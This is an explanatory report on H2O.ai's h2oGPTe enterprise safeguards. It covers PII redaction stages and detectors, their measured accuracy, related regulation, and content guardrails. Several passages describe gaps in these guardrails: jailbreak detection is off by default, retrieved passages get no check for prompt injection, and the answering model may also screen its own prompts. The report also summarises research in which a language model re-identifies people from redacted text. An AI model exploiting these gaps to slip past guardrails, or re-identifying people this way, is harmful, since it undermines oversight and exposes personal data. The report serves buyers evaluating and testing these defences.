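# H2O.ai's guardrails and personal-data redaction for enterprise generative AI

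## What H2O.ai offers and what its customers must satisfy

Enterprise h2oGPTe is commercial software that companies and public agencies use to apply language models to their own documents. Its maker, H2O.ai, is a machine-learning company in Mountain View, California, founded in 2012 by Sri Ambati, who still leads it. The company says more than 20,000 organisations use its technology. *H2O.ai Unveils Agentic AI that Converges Generative and Predictive AI*, a press release of November 2024, lists Commonwealth Bank and Wells Fargo among its investors. H2O.ai also names both banks as customers today, so their use of its technology may be a weaker recommendation than that of customers with no stake in the company.

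The product has three kinds of safeguard. It can find and redact personal data (personally identifiable information, or PII), block unsafe or off-topic content, and tie its answers to passages in the customer's documents. Nearly all public descriptions of these safeguards come from H2O.ai's own marketing and technical documentation. The documentation is more useful because it sets out defaults and exceptions, but it describes how the safeguards are meant to work, not how well they perform.

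### The open project and the commercial product

h2oGPTe has nearly the same name as h2oGPT, an older open-source project. Candel, McKinney and colleagues (2023), all at H2O.ai, presented a family of language models that are free for commercial use and have 7 to 40 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), along with software for searching private documents. Their paper, *h2oGPT*, argues for open models partly on privacy grounds, because anyone who uses a hosted model has to send data to someone else's servers. According to a feature list on Mintlify, a documentation host, h2oGPT runs entirely on the owner's hardware unless the owner connects a remote model.

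Keeping data on a company's own premises helps protect it, but does not detect a Social Security number in a prompt. The closest thing to a content safeguard that Candel and colleagues describe is a step that removes profanity from training data, which shapes a model before release but checks nothing once people are using it. It is unclear whether the open code ever gained guardrails or redaction, and it is unlikely to gain them now. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of software repositories, lists the project as archived, with its last change on 9 October 2025. A team that adopts h2oGPT today should assume that it must supply its own checks. The safeguards described below are those of h2oGPTe.

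### The basic terms

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. This process does not guarantee a true answer, and the model has never seen an organisation's private files. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant passages in those files and gives them to the model along with the question, which also makes a true answer somewhat more likely. h2oGPTe groups documents into Collections, each with its own settings, so the personnel department can redact names in its Collection while the sales department leaves them in.

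A guardrail is a check, separate from the step that generates the answer, that blocks or alters what goes into the model or comes out of it. Most guardrails are statistical, so they make mistakes, and two numbers describe how often. Recall is the share of real cases that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. If a batch of contracts contains 100 Social Security numbers and a detector flags 90 strings, 80 of them correctly, its recall is 80% (80/100) and its precision is about 89% (80/90). It leaves 20 Social Security numbers readable and redacts 10 harmless strings, perhaps invoice numbers.

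H2O.ai says in its release notes, *What's new in h2oGPTe v1.5*, that it combines several PII detectors "for maximum precision and recall". It gives no figures there, and improving one usually worsens the other. If the system redacts whatever any one detector flags, an extra detector cannot lower recall, but it adds its own false alarms.

### One question on its way through the system

An insurer's staff might load claim files into a Collection and then ask questions about them. When they add a file, h2oGPTe turns any scans and recordings into text and stores the passages in a vector database, which finds text by similarity of meaning. According to *Handling PII in h2oGPTe*, the first check for personal data happens during this step, which H2O.ai calls ingestion, before h2oGPTe stores the text. The Collection's settings determine whether the system lets a detected phone number through, redacts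 it or refuses the file. Redaction replaces the number with a label for its type of data or, in the example PDF in *Tutorial 7*, a black bar. Files that staff upload only for an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps) skip this check.

The clerk now asks whether a claimant reported the damage within thirty days. One guardrail checks the prompt for attempts to bypass the model's safety rules, and another, the Guardrail LLM, sorts the prompt into categories of unsafe content. If the prompt counts as unsafe, the clerk sees an error message and the model writes nothing. The PII settings also apply to the clerk's prompt and to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every question.

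h2oGPTe fetches the passages that best match the question and adds them to the text it sends to the model. H2O.ai says the input check covers the user's text and the system prompt, but doesn't mention these passages. An insurer that lets personal data through at ingestion and redacts only at input should therefore not assume that the data is removed from the passages before they reach the model. Testing with a marked document would show whether it is removed in a given installation.

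When guardrails are active, h2oGPTe then also checks the model's answer for unsafe content and personal data, in batches as the model produces it. If the answer violates a guardrail, the system removes any text the clerk could already see and shows a notice in its place. The remaining safeguard is citations, which point the clerk to the passages behind the answer but help only if the clerk follows them.

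PII detection is off by default in most installations, so the product redacts nothing until someone configures it. An administrator can set a policy for the whole system, or someone can switch on the controls for a single Collection.

### What H2O.ai has claimed and shipped

The notes for version 1.4 mention neither guardrails nor redaction. Both arrived with version 1.5, which appears to date from 2024, based on the models H2O.ai listed with it. In that version, the guardrails covered only user prompts, while the PII checks covered documents, model inputs and model outputs. The current documentation also describes guardrails on generated answers.

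H2O.ai's November 2024 press release says these configurable mechanisms let enterprises "comply with stringent policies and ethics standards". The undated product page *h2oGPTe Agentic AI converges generative AI and predictive with purpose-built SLMs* uses much the same wording but also says the guardrails and PII controls help "prevent unauthorized access".

That last claim is wrong, or at best loose. Permissions decide who may open what, while a content filter looks at text without checking whether the reader is entitled to see it. A plan for an unannounced merger may contain no personal data and nothing unsafe, so it would pass every filter described above and reach anyone who could query the Collection. Conversely, a payroll officer may be entitled to see bank details that a filter hides. The claim could charitably mean that redaction leaves less for an intruder to find, but that limits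 the damage from unauthorised access and does not prevent such access.

H2O.ai added role-based access control in version 1.6.0, which *What's new in h2oGPTe v1.6.x* dates to 31 January 2025, with separate permissions for sharing a Collection and making it public. The same release split the guardrail and PII settings so that customers could adjust one without changing the other. The separate settings may have taken time to reach every screen or manual, since an edition of *Tutorial 7* for version 1.6.18 still shows a single menu with choices such as "Enable guardrails, redact sensitive PII". In May 2025 the company advertised "improved guardrails and PII detection" in *H2O.ai Debuts New Agentic AI Features* (2025), but did not say how much they had improved or on what test.

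The 1.7 series of h2oGPTe began on 7 April 2026. H2O.ai's changelog, *What's new in h2oGPTe v1.7.x*, lists a fix for a fault that could let content that had violated a guardrail appear in the chat history. A customer on an older release has reason to ask whether the fault affects its records. Version 1.7.1, later in April, extended PII detection to more languages, and a July release added a page of statistics on guardrail violations. The changelog runs to version 1.7.5, dated 17 September 2026.

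H2O.ai's sales pitch has also changed. Its current product page, *Enterprise h2oGPTe*, mentions neither guardrails nor PII. The page is undated but lists company news from 2026. It advertises single sign-on, role-based access, Collections with access control, a log of every prompt and answer, and evaluation in Eval Studio, H2O.ai's testing tool. The company still promises "customizable guardrails" in the documentation page *What is Enterprise h2oGPTe?*, but the newer list better matches what controls access.

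### What law and regulators ask of the buyer

European customers must first satisfy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 requires an organisation to limit personal data to what is necessary for its purpose, a principle known as data minimisation, and Article 25 adds that this limit should apply by default. Both duties fall on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which is usually H2O.ai's customer. A product that ships with PII detection off leaves the customer to act on them. Redacting only the answers does little for minimisation, because the system still stores and searches a claimant's address even though the clerk can't see it. Redaction at ingestion does more, but only for the personal data that the detectors catch. The insurer must still decide whether it needs to load the file at all.

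The EU's AI Act places separate duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The demanding duties apply to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Searching an archive of supplier contracts is not normally high-risk. For high-risk uses, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. A content filter alone satisfies none of these duties, though an audit log helps with the record-keeping.

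None of the Article 26 duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. If a buyer signs a contract for several years now, both dates will probably fall within its term.

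The broadest guidance in the United States is the voluntary Generative AI Profile, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024 as a companion to its framework for managing AI risk. Its suggested actions include checking the sources and citations in a system's outputs, before deployment and during use, and deliberately attacking the system to see whether it leaks private information. An organisation that follows the Profile would therefore have to test h2oGPTe's safeguards itself as well as switch them on.

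For fifteen years, banks had a more specific text in SR 11-7, the 2011 supervisory guidance on model risk, which is the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, replaced it on 17 April 2026. One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), explains in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI, and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. A vendor that says its guardrail "supports SR 11-7" is now citing a withdrawn document.

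The new scope excludes the language model that writes the answers. But the regulators define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, and a small classifier that scores a prompt as a likely attack, or a string of text as a likely name, looks much like a model in that sense. Whether an examiner would treat it as one is an open question. If so, under the principles the bank would test the classifier, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and validate vendors' products as well as its own. For a redaction tool, that would mean measuring recall on the bank's own documents.

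Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May 2026 that despite the exclusion, she expects other risk-management and governance practices to cover generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. When the three regulators issued the guidance, they also announced plans to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

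Before federal agencies put data in a commercial cloud service, they look for approval under FedRAMP, the government's programme for vetting the security of such services. *H2O.ai achieves FedRAMP High Certification* (2026), dated 20 May, announces that H2O.ai Cloud for Government has reached the programme's highest level. FedRAMP's official list has an entry for H2O.AI for Government, number FR2521554684, with the status "FedRAMP Certified", but the entry gives no level, so "High" rests on the company's announcement. In May 2026 the FedRAMP Marketplace showed one authorization for the service and no reuse of it. The certificate applies to the government cloud and does not cover a copy that a bank runs in its own data centre. It concerns the security of the hosting service and does not measure how many Social Security numbers the redaction step misses.

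## Finding and redacting personal data

An administrator who turns on PII controls for a Collection chooses where h2oGPTe looks for personal data, which detectors it uses and what it does when it finds some. The choice of detectors matters most, because even the strictest action has no effect on a phone number that the detectors miss.

### Where to look and what to do

The administrator chooses Allow, Redact or Fail for each of the three stages (ingestion, model input and model output). Fail stops the job with an error message. Each choice applies to every type of data the Collection flags, so a Collection can't redact phone numbers at ingestion while refusing files that contain passport numbers.

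Redaction at ingestion is the most thorough option. *Handling PII in h2oGPTe* says it changes the original document as well as the extracted text, and *Create a Collection* adds that no part of the system can access the data afterwards. The customer should therefore keep an untouched copy elsewhere, in case a detector mistakes a policy number for a bank account number and hides it from everyone who uses the Collection. The Fail option is stricter, but a single false alarm can keep out a 200-page claim file.

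The input check acts on what the model is about to receive and doesn't change the stored document. *Handling PII in h2oGPTe* doesn't mention retrieved passages, but *Create a Collection* includes "document context" in this check, and *GuardrailsSettings*, a page of H2O.ai's programming reference, agrees. h2oGPTe therefore probably checks retrieved passages too, though only a test would confirm this.

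The output check comes too late to keep data from the model. If another company hosts the model, the claimant's address has left the insurer's network by the time the check runs.

Redaction can also remove information that users need from the Collection. The insurer's clerk wanted to know whether a claimant reported damage within thirty days, which is impossible to tell if the Collection redacts dates at ingestion. Developers could easily cause this by accident. H2O.ai's *Tutorial 2*, written for version 1.6.13, shows them how to fetch a ready-made group of settings that redacts at all three stages and flags dates, times and amounts of money. If redaction replaces every name with the same placeholder, the model also can't distinguish the claimant from the witness.

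### What the controls do not reach

PII detection is off by default, and it leaves gaps even when switched on. When staff upload files for agents only, the agents work from the unredacted originals. For audio files, h2oGPTe redacts personal data only after transcribing the speech, and H2O.ai describes no step that removes personal data, such as a spoken account number, from the recording itself.

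Redacting personal data in the system's own logs requires a separate setting. Since version 1.7.1, administrators have been able to redact usernames, email addresses, group memberships, document names, file paths and source addresses in runtime logs, according to *What's new in h2oGPTe v1.7.x*. A document's name can be as sensitive as its contents, as with a file called "Smith dismissal letter". This redaction is off by default, while logging of users' IP addresses is on. Operators can also list words that must not appear in logs, and h2oGPTe replaces any message containing one of them. The 1.7.1 notes describe log redaction as working "across all services", but version 1.7.3 extended it to the API gateway, the component that receives requests from other software. The gateway's logs are therefore worth checking separately on versions between the two.

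### How the four detectors work

A regular expression, or regex, describes a pattern of characters. For example, `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}` matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and four digits. Regexes work well for identifiers with a fixed format, including an insurer's own claim numbers, but are of little use for names.

H2O.ai's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a regex matches. *Create a Collection* describes the patterns as prohibited in user inputs, and *Tutorial 2* specifies that a match stops the prompt. But *What's new in h2oGPTe v1.5* lists regexes among the PII detection methods, and the system can allow, redact or refuse what those methods find. An administrator who adds a pattern to redact claim numbers in documents might instead block every prompt in which a clerk mentions one. Testing the pattern on one document and one prompt would show how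 the system handles each.

Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, uses patterns to find structured items such as card numbers and a language-processing model to find names and places in ordinary sentences. It also uses surrounding words and custom logic to find some national identity numbers, according to Microsoft's *Supported entities*. Presidio suits a mixture of forms and free text, but Microsoft warns in *Presidio* that there is "no guarantee" it will find all sensitive information.

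H2O.ai's own classifier builds on ModernBERT, a fairly small language model that labels text instead of writing it. H2O.ai has trained it further to give each word, or part of a word, either a label such as GIVENNAME or no label. The model uses the words on both sides, so it can learn that "Paris" is probably a person in "Paris filed the claim" and a city in "the parcel came from Paris". An older edition of *Create a Collection* describes a classifier built on DeBERTa, an earlier, similar model.

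The fourth method gives a general language model a list of custom labels and asks it to find matching text. This suits information with no fixed form, such as a diagnosis or the name of a child's school. However, the model has to receive the text before redaction, so if it runs on an outside provider's servers, that provider receives the Social Security number the customer wanted to hide. H2O.ai tells customers to validate the results and to follow their own privacy policies when they use external models. For a sensitive Collection, a model on the customer's own hardware is safer.

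### The Social Security number in the tutorial

*Tutorial 7* demonstrates redaction with a PDF that contains the number 001-01-0001 directly below the words "Social Security Number". With the ingestion action set to Redact, h2oGPTe covers the number with a black bar. The tutorial does not identify which detector found the number, but most of them should be able to, since it is labeled and has the usual hyphens. A scanned form with "SSN 001 01 0001" in the margin would be a harder and more useful test.

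The tutorial also suggests a regex for Social Security numbers, which *Tutorial 2* repeats. In the plain text of both pages the pattern lacks the backslash before each "d". The difference is important because `\d` means any digit and a bare "d" means the letter. Without backslashes, the pattern matches "0dd-dd-dddd" and misses 001-01-0001. The backslashes may have disappeared when H2O.ai prepared the pages for the web, but anyone who copies the pattern in that form gets a filter that does nothing and gives no warning. The working version is:

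`(?!0{3})(?!6{3})[0-8]\d{2}-(?!0{2})\d{2}-(?!0{4})\d{4}`

This matches the number in the PDF and rejects numbers that begin with 000, 666 or 9, which the United States does not issue. It still misses numbers without hyphens.

### A shorter list of labels

Administrators choose which types of data the detectors flag. H2O.ai advertised 59 types for its own classifier in version 1.5, and *Tutorial 2* lists 60. The current list has 21. Some of the dropped labels, such as CURRENCYSYMBOL and ORDINALDIRECTION, hardly described personal data and probably caused needless redaction. Others covered data worth protecting, such as passwords, PINs, vehicle identification numbers and number plates. The new list adds passports, driving licences, national identity cards and ages.

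Several names have changed too, so SSN is now SOCIALNUM. Customers who upgrade should check any script that still uses the old names.

H2O.ai sorts the labels for personal data into sensitive and non-sensitive groups. The older edition of *Tutorial 7* defines sensitive PII as data whose disclosure could cause substantial harm, including discrimination, but the current list puts Presidio's label for nationality, religion and political affiliation in the non-sensitive group. A customer that flags only the sensitive group would leave a person's religion, name and telephone number readable.

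Version 1.7.1 added multilingual detection, which according to H2O.ai extended protection "beyond English-only content". The release notes don't list the languages or identify the detector. Presidio already covered English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese in version 1.5, and H2O.ai's documentation now also lists Portuguese. The larger change may therefore be in H2O.ai's own classifier, but a customer with Polish documents, for example, has no published basis for relying on it.

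### How accurate the detectors are

H2O.ai does not appear to have published precision or recall for either version of its classifier. *What's new in h2oGPTe v1.6.33* mentions "improved accuracy" and *Handling PII in h2oGPTe* mentions better detection of phone numbers, but neither gives figures. The company has a public repository for a DeBERTa classifier, *deberta_finetuned_pii*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The description of a model with the same name, from the developer lakshyakh93, closely matches H2O.ai's older labels and also gives no scores. Neither page states that one model is a copy of the other.

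Presidio has had more outside testing. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared it with Qwen2.5-3B, a small general language model, on 100 tidy English examples and 560 messy ones with typing errors, missing punctuation or slang. They filled templates with invented personal data, so they knew exactly what the detectors should find. The share that each detector found varied greatly by type:

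| Type of data | Presidio, tidy text | Presidio, messy text | Qwen2.5-3B, tidy text | Qwen2.5-3B, messy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Person | 97% | 95% | 73% | 78% |
| Email address | 100% | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Phone number | 80% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card number | 90% | 70% | 100% | 54% |
| Location | 73% | 46% | 94% | 47% |

These figures don't directly measure redaction rates. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the right text at all, so part of an item could remain readable. They also counted a card number labelled as a Social Security number as a miss, although a redaction tool that flags both types would still have hidden it. Many of the locations were invented towns such as "Salaston", which probably lowered Presidio's scores compared with real addresses. On messy text, more than half of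 the items Presidio flagged as dates of birth were false alarms.

Two other tests had similar results. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio found every email address in two datasets, but its precision and recall for locations were only 0.52 to 0.62. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio had high recall but redacted too many ordinary numbers from maths lessons, which could also be a problem with an insurer's files because they are full of numbers.

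Broader tests give much lower scores. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. On the most sensitive types, which include health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, Presidio's recall was 0.07. The general language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.74 and 0.77. Presidio was at a disadvantage because it has no built-in label for many of those types, and the language models may have had an advantage because a language model wrote the test records. But a customer using Presidio on multilingual medical files would face the same lack of labels.

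Presidio also does badly in *PIIBench* (2026), which merges data from several sources and requires detectors to match both the exact text and its type. Presidio found 13% of items overall and none of the 23 credit card numbers. Its score for Social Security numbers was close to zero, though it had perfect recall for them in Zafar and Nowaczyk's test. According to the benchmark's notes, this is partly because Presidio's pattern covers only US numbers. A different DeBERTa classifier, trained on a single dataset of personal data, found less than 4% of items. This result shows how badly such a classifier can do on unfamiliar data and labels, but it doesn't measure H2O.ai's model.

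Redaction may also miss disguised personal data. OpenAI's *Contains PII* check, which also uses Presidio, converts unusual characters to their standard forms before scanning and can search for data in encoded text. H2O.ai's documentation doesn't describe a similar step, so a buyer should include a few disguised numbers in its tests.

### What combining detectors can achieve

H2O.ai's combination of detectors raises recall more when the detectors miss different items. Suppose a Collection contains 20,000 identifiers. A detector with 95% recall leaves 1,000 of them exposed. If a second detector has the same recall and its misses are independent of the first one's, it catches 95% of those and leaves 50. If both detectors miss the same items, all 1,000 remain exposed. If each detector also raises 2,000 false alarms, with none in common, precision in the independent case falls from about 90% to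 83%, because the system redacts 4,000 harmless strings along with 19,950 identifiers.

Real detectors fall between these extremes. Zafar and Nowaczyk also tested spaCy, the language-processing software that Presidio uses by default to find names and places. Its recall on those two types was identical to Presidio's, so combining them would probably gain nothing. Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B differed more in their mistakes, which is a good argument for combining different kinds of detector. Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend this but did not measure a combined system.

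A detector that misses an oddly written account number at ingestion will probably miss it again when h2oGPTe sends the same passage to the model. A second check with the same detector mostly helps with text that the first check didn't cover, such as the clerk's question.

### Health data and the HIPAA list

American health organisations have a concrete list against which to compare the labels. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), they can use health information more freely once they have de-identified it. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US health department, covers two methods. One relies on an expert's assessment of the risk. The other, Safe Harbor, requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier, most of which appear in Accountable's *Understanding HIPAA's 18 Identifiers*. The current labels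 of Presidio and H2O.ai's classifier together cover them unevenly:

| Coverage | Safe Harbor identifiers |
|---|---|
| A label fits | Names, places smaller than a state, dates, phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, account numbers, web addresses, IP addresses |
| A label fits some cases | Health plan numbers (Medicare only), certificate and licence numbers (mainly driving and medical licences), device identifiers (mobile phones' IMEI numbers) |
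| No label | Medical record numbers, vehicle identifiers, biometric identifiers, full-face photographs, any other unique number or code |

A hospital could write a regex for its own record numbers or define custom labels for a language model, but neither would detect a face in a scanned photograph or a voice in a recording. Even for identifiers in the top row, a label means only that a detector looks for them. Safe Harbor requires their removal, and also requires that the organisation has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Some risk of identification remains even when an organisation applies either de-identification method properly, according to JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*.

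### Why redacted text can still identify someone

A person's occupation, home state and marital status may each be shared by millions of people, but combined with a date of birth they may identify just one. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *RAT-Bench*. They drew 100 profiles from US census data and had a language model write medical conversations, meeting transcripts and chatbot sessions based on them. Each text contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones. After an anonymisation tool processed each text, another language model tried to recover the identifiers. Krčo and colleagues counted a person as re-identified if the second model recovered a direct identifier, or enough indirect ones to narrow the US population to fewer than five people.

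After redaction by Presidio, the attacker could still re-identify 41% of people when the text gave the details in standard form, and 77% when it gave them in unusual forms. On a smaller set of texts in standard form, the rate was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. Krčo and colleagues chose people with distinctive combinations of details, so the rates would be lower for an ordinary batch of claim files. The attack method is still relevant to h2oGPTe, whose current labels include age and city but not gender, occupation, education or marital status. A file can therefore keep all four of those details even if every detector works perfectly.

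Custom labels for such details would reduce the risk but also remove much of what makes the documents worth searching. Under the GDPR, text without direct identifiers that can still be traced to a person is pseudonymous, and the law still applies to it. An insurer that redacts its claim files at ingestion has less personal data to protect, but it must still limit who can open the Collection and how long it keeps the files.

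## Blocking unsafe and off-topic content

h2oGPTe's PII controls can remove a phone number and let the rest of a message through. Its guardrails for unsafe and off-topic content block the prompt or answer and show an error instead. A false alarm can therefore cost the user the whole answer.

*System Settings*, a manual page for administrators, describes these guardrails most fully. It covers version 1.7.7, which H2O.ai marks as in progress. The changelog and *h2ogpte 1.7.5*, the PyPI download page for the product's Python client, both stop at 1.7.5, so customers may not yet have everything in the current manual.

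### The two checks

One check looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety rules. Version 1.5 used Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that labels each prompt as an attack or as harmless. Prompt Guard is still available, but *System Settings* calls it "legacy". By default, a general language model now does this check, which adds one or two seconds to each prompt, while Prompt Guard takes less than one second. The default seems to have changed in version 1.7.5, because H2O.ai warns customers upgrading from earlier releases that the same prompts may get different verdicts.

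Jailbreak detection is off until someone selects it, even in a Collection with other guardrails on. For version 1.5, H2O.ai also advertised detection of prompt injection, in which outside text carries instructions that the model may follow. The current setting offers only the jailbreak label and applies it to prompts. H2O.ai describes no equivalent check on retrieved passages, so a customer that loads documents from untrusted sources shouldn't count on one.

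The other check uses the Guardrail LLM. h2oGPTe gives this model the message and a list of categories, each with a written definition, and the model returns the category that fits, or "Safe" if none does. If that category is also on a separate list of categories to flag, h2oGPTe stops and shows an error message. In *Tutorial 2*, a request for instructions to make a nerve gas bomb produces the error "Detected guardrail violation: Indiscriminate Weapons".

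Having two lists matters when categories overlap. In a later edition of *Tutorial 7*, the Guardrail LLM classifies "How can I make a bomb?" as Violent Crimes, although Indiscriminate Weapons also seems to fit. If the model returns only one category, an administrator who flags Indiscriminate Weapons but not Violent Crimes could let that question through.

### The 14 default categories

| Concern | Default categories |
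|---|---|
| Crime and violence | Violent Crimes, Non-Violent Crimes, Sex-Related Crimes, Child Sexual Exploitation, Indiscriminate Weapons |
| Abuse, self-harm and explicit material | Hate, Suicide & Self-Harm, Sexual Content |
| Other people's rights | Defamation, Privacy, Intellectual Property |
| Unreliable or risky information | Specialized Advice, Elections |
| Attacks on the system that runs code | Code Interpreter Abuse |

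The names come from Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. H2O.ai writes the definitions itself. In version 1.6.13, most were a single sentence. "Sexual Content", for example, was defined only as messages that contain erotica. The current definitions also list exceptions, such as news reporting, fiction and medical discussion, which should reduce false alarms.

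At least one category, "Privacy", has become broader. It used to cover sensitive, nonpublic information that could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security. It now covers any PII, including a real person's phone number, email address or date of birth. If an insurer leaves phone numbers unredacted so that its clerks can call claimants, this guardrail could still block answers that contain them. Anyone who sets the PII actions to Allow should therefore check this category too.

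Administrators and users can edit a category's definition in a Collection's settings, delete a category or add their own. But changing any guardrail setting, or switching guardrails on by hand, saves the current text of every definition into that Collection. The Collection then stops receiving H2O.ai's improvements, even to categories nobody edited, and resetting a category doesn't undo this. Only Collections that inherit the system-wide defaults unchanged stay up to date.

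### Keeping an assistant on one subject

The same mechanism can enforce a business rule. *Tutorial 2* sets up an assistant for H2O Driverless AI, the company's software for building predictive models, and replaces the usual categories with three:

| Category | What it covers | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| H2O-Driverless-AI | Questions about the product, such as installation and troubleshooting | No |
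| Polite | Greetings and questions about the chatbot itself | No |
| Non-H2O-Driverless-AI | Other H2O.ai products, general AI topics and anything else off-topic | Yes |

When a user asks "What is H2O MLOps?", the Guardrail LLM puts the question in the third category because MLOps is a different H2O.ai product. That category is flagged, so h2oGPTe returns an error. The tutorial's script catches the error and prints a courteous message that the question is outside the assistant's scope. "Hello" goes into the Polite category, which is not flagged, so the model answers it.

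h2oGPTe has no separate notion of safety here. It flags whatever the customer defines and lists, whether that is nerve gas or a rival product. This makes the feature flexible, but the tutorial's three categories no longer include any of the 14 safety categories. A question about nerve gas would still fail as off-topic, while a question about using Driverless AI to choose targets for a scam might count as on-topic and pass. It would be safer to add the off-topic category to the default ones. In current versions, system-wide guardrails can also supply them, because h2oGPTe merges those with the Collection's own.

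The tutorial also defines its categories in terms of questions, since it dates from a version whose documentation describes checks on prompts. Current versions also check answers, so a correct answer about Driverless AI that mentions MLOps could conceivably count as off-topic. A customer adapting the example should write definitions that suit both questions and answers.

Topic limits of this kind can be too strict. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, found that classifiers given few or no examples of the task rejected many valid questions as off-topic, and it trained its own model instead. H2O.ai's example relies on a written definition and includes no past questions. A reasonable test before launch would be to try a few dozen real questions from staff, including some near the boundary of the allowed topic.

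### Broad defaults in a bank or hospital

"Specialized Advice" is the default most likely to interfere with ordinary work. In version 1.6.13 it covered any message containing specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which is much of what a bank or hospital would want the system to help with. The current, narrower definition covers directive advice tailored to a specific person or situation, including requests for such advice, and excludes general educational information.

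Under the current wording, a nurse could probably ask how a drug affects the kidneys but might get an error when asking what dose to give a particular patient. A bank's staff could ask how bonds work but perhaps not whether a named client should buy them. These limits are sensible for a public chatbot, but a hospital may have bought the software so that clinicians could ask dosing questions based on its own guidelines.

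The hospital could delete the category from its clinical Collection or rewrite it to allow answers based on approved guidelines. Rewriting it keeps some protection but freezes the other 13 categories.

An administrator can also lock the default categories so that nobody, including administrators, can remove them from a Collection that inherited them. *All settings and configurations* lists no exceptions by user or role, so it would make sense to decide which Collections need specialised advice before turning on the lock.

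The lock is off by default, so users can remove the guardrails that their Collections inherit. H2O.ai recommends enabling guardrails for new Collections in production, but that step alone doesn't make them compulsory or change existing Collections.

### When the same model answers and checks

According to *Tutorial 2*, the model that answered a question in version 1.6.13 also served as the Guardrail LLM by default. *Tutorial 7* tells customers to contact their administrator to use Llama Guard 3 or another model instead.

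With this arrangement, the customer doesn't have to host a second model, and a capable general model can apply a category it wasn't trained on, such as "Non-H2O-Driverless-AI". Meta trained Llama Guard 3 for a particular set of safety categories, so it is probably less suited to an insurer's rules about which products its assistant may discuss.

The drawback is that a model that fails to detect a dangerous request may classify it as safe and then answer it. The model will probably still flag some requests it would otherwise have answered, because classifying a message against a written definition is a narrower task than replying to it. But a second model with different training is more likely to catch what the first one misses, for the same reason that different kinds of PII detector work better together.

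The default also makes the guardrail's strictness depend on which model answers. h2oGPTe can automatically route questions to a model that fits the customer's cost limits, so a cheaper model might both answer the question and apply the guardrail. If a customer tests its guardrails with one model, the results don't show how strict they will be when staff choose another.

It is unclear whether the default still holds. The current manual says the guardrails LLM follows the installation's "guardrails model and cost settings", but doesn't name the model used if nobody chooses one. This matters more now that the jailbreak check uses the same LLM as the category check instead of Prompt Guard, a separate model. On an installation that still has the old default, one model could screen a prompt for jailbreaks, classify it and answer it. An administrator can avoid this by choosing a separate guardrail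 model or by going back to Prompt Guard for jailbreaks.

There is now another option. An administrator can make NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails available, which checks prompts and answers with a dedicated content-safety model. *Create a Collection* lists several restrictions:

- NeMo uses NVIDIA's own categories and ignores the customer's, so it can't keep an assistant on one subject.
- At least one of the ignored categories must stay selected, or NeMo doesn't run at all.
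- Checks during ingestion still use the built-in Guardrail LLM.
- A Collection can't use NeMo while the default categories are locked.

Customers can run NVIDIA's model on their own hardware or call NVIDIA's hosted version. Calling the hosted version sends the text being checked to NVIDIA, which matters to customers who chose h2oGPTe to keep documents in-house.

A language model can also fail to return a usable classification, for example by refusing to classify an unpleasant message. h2oGPTe then blocks the message by default, in some cases after one retry. This is safer, but an unreliable guardrail model will also block harmless messages. Administrators can instead set h2oGPTe to log the failure and let the message through.

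### From prompts to answers, files and agents

The guardrails in version 1.5 checked only prompts, so they could miss a harmful answer to a harmless question, for instance when a retrieved document contained something offensive. H2O.ai has since added checks on answers. According to *What's new in h2oGPTe v1.7.x*, version 1.7.3 extended the guardrails to multimodal content, such as images, in agents' conversations.

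The current manual also describes checks on individual agent steps and on the files that agents create. Optional settings cover speech transcribed from audio and video, ingested images, and sampled video frames, though an image that appears briefly between two sampled frames could be missed. The manual describes no category check on ordinary text documents at ingestion, so an abusive letter can enter a Collection and cause a block only when a prompt or answer repeats it.

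Answers are harder to check than prompts because users expect to see text as the model writes it. As a compromise, h2oGPTe checks answers in batches. According to *Handling PII in h2oGPTe*, the first batch can take a few seconds to appear, and a short answer may appear all at once. If a later batch violates a guardrail, h2oGPTe withdraws the earlier ones too.

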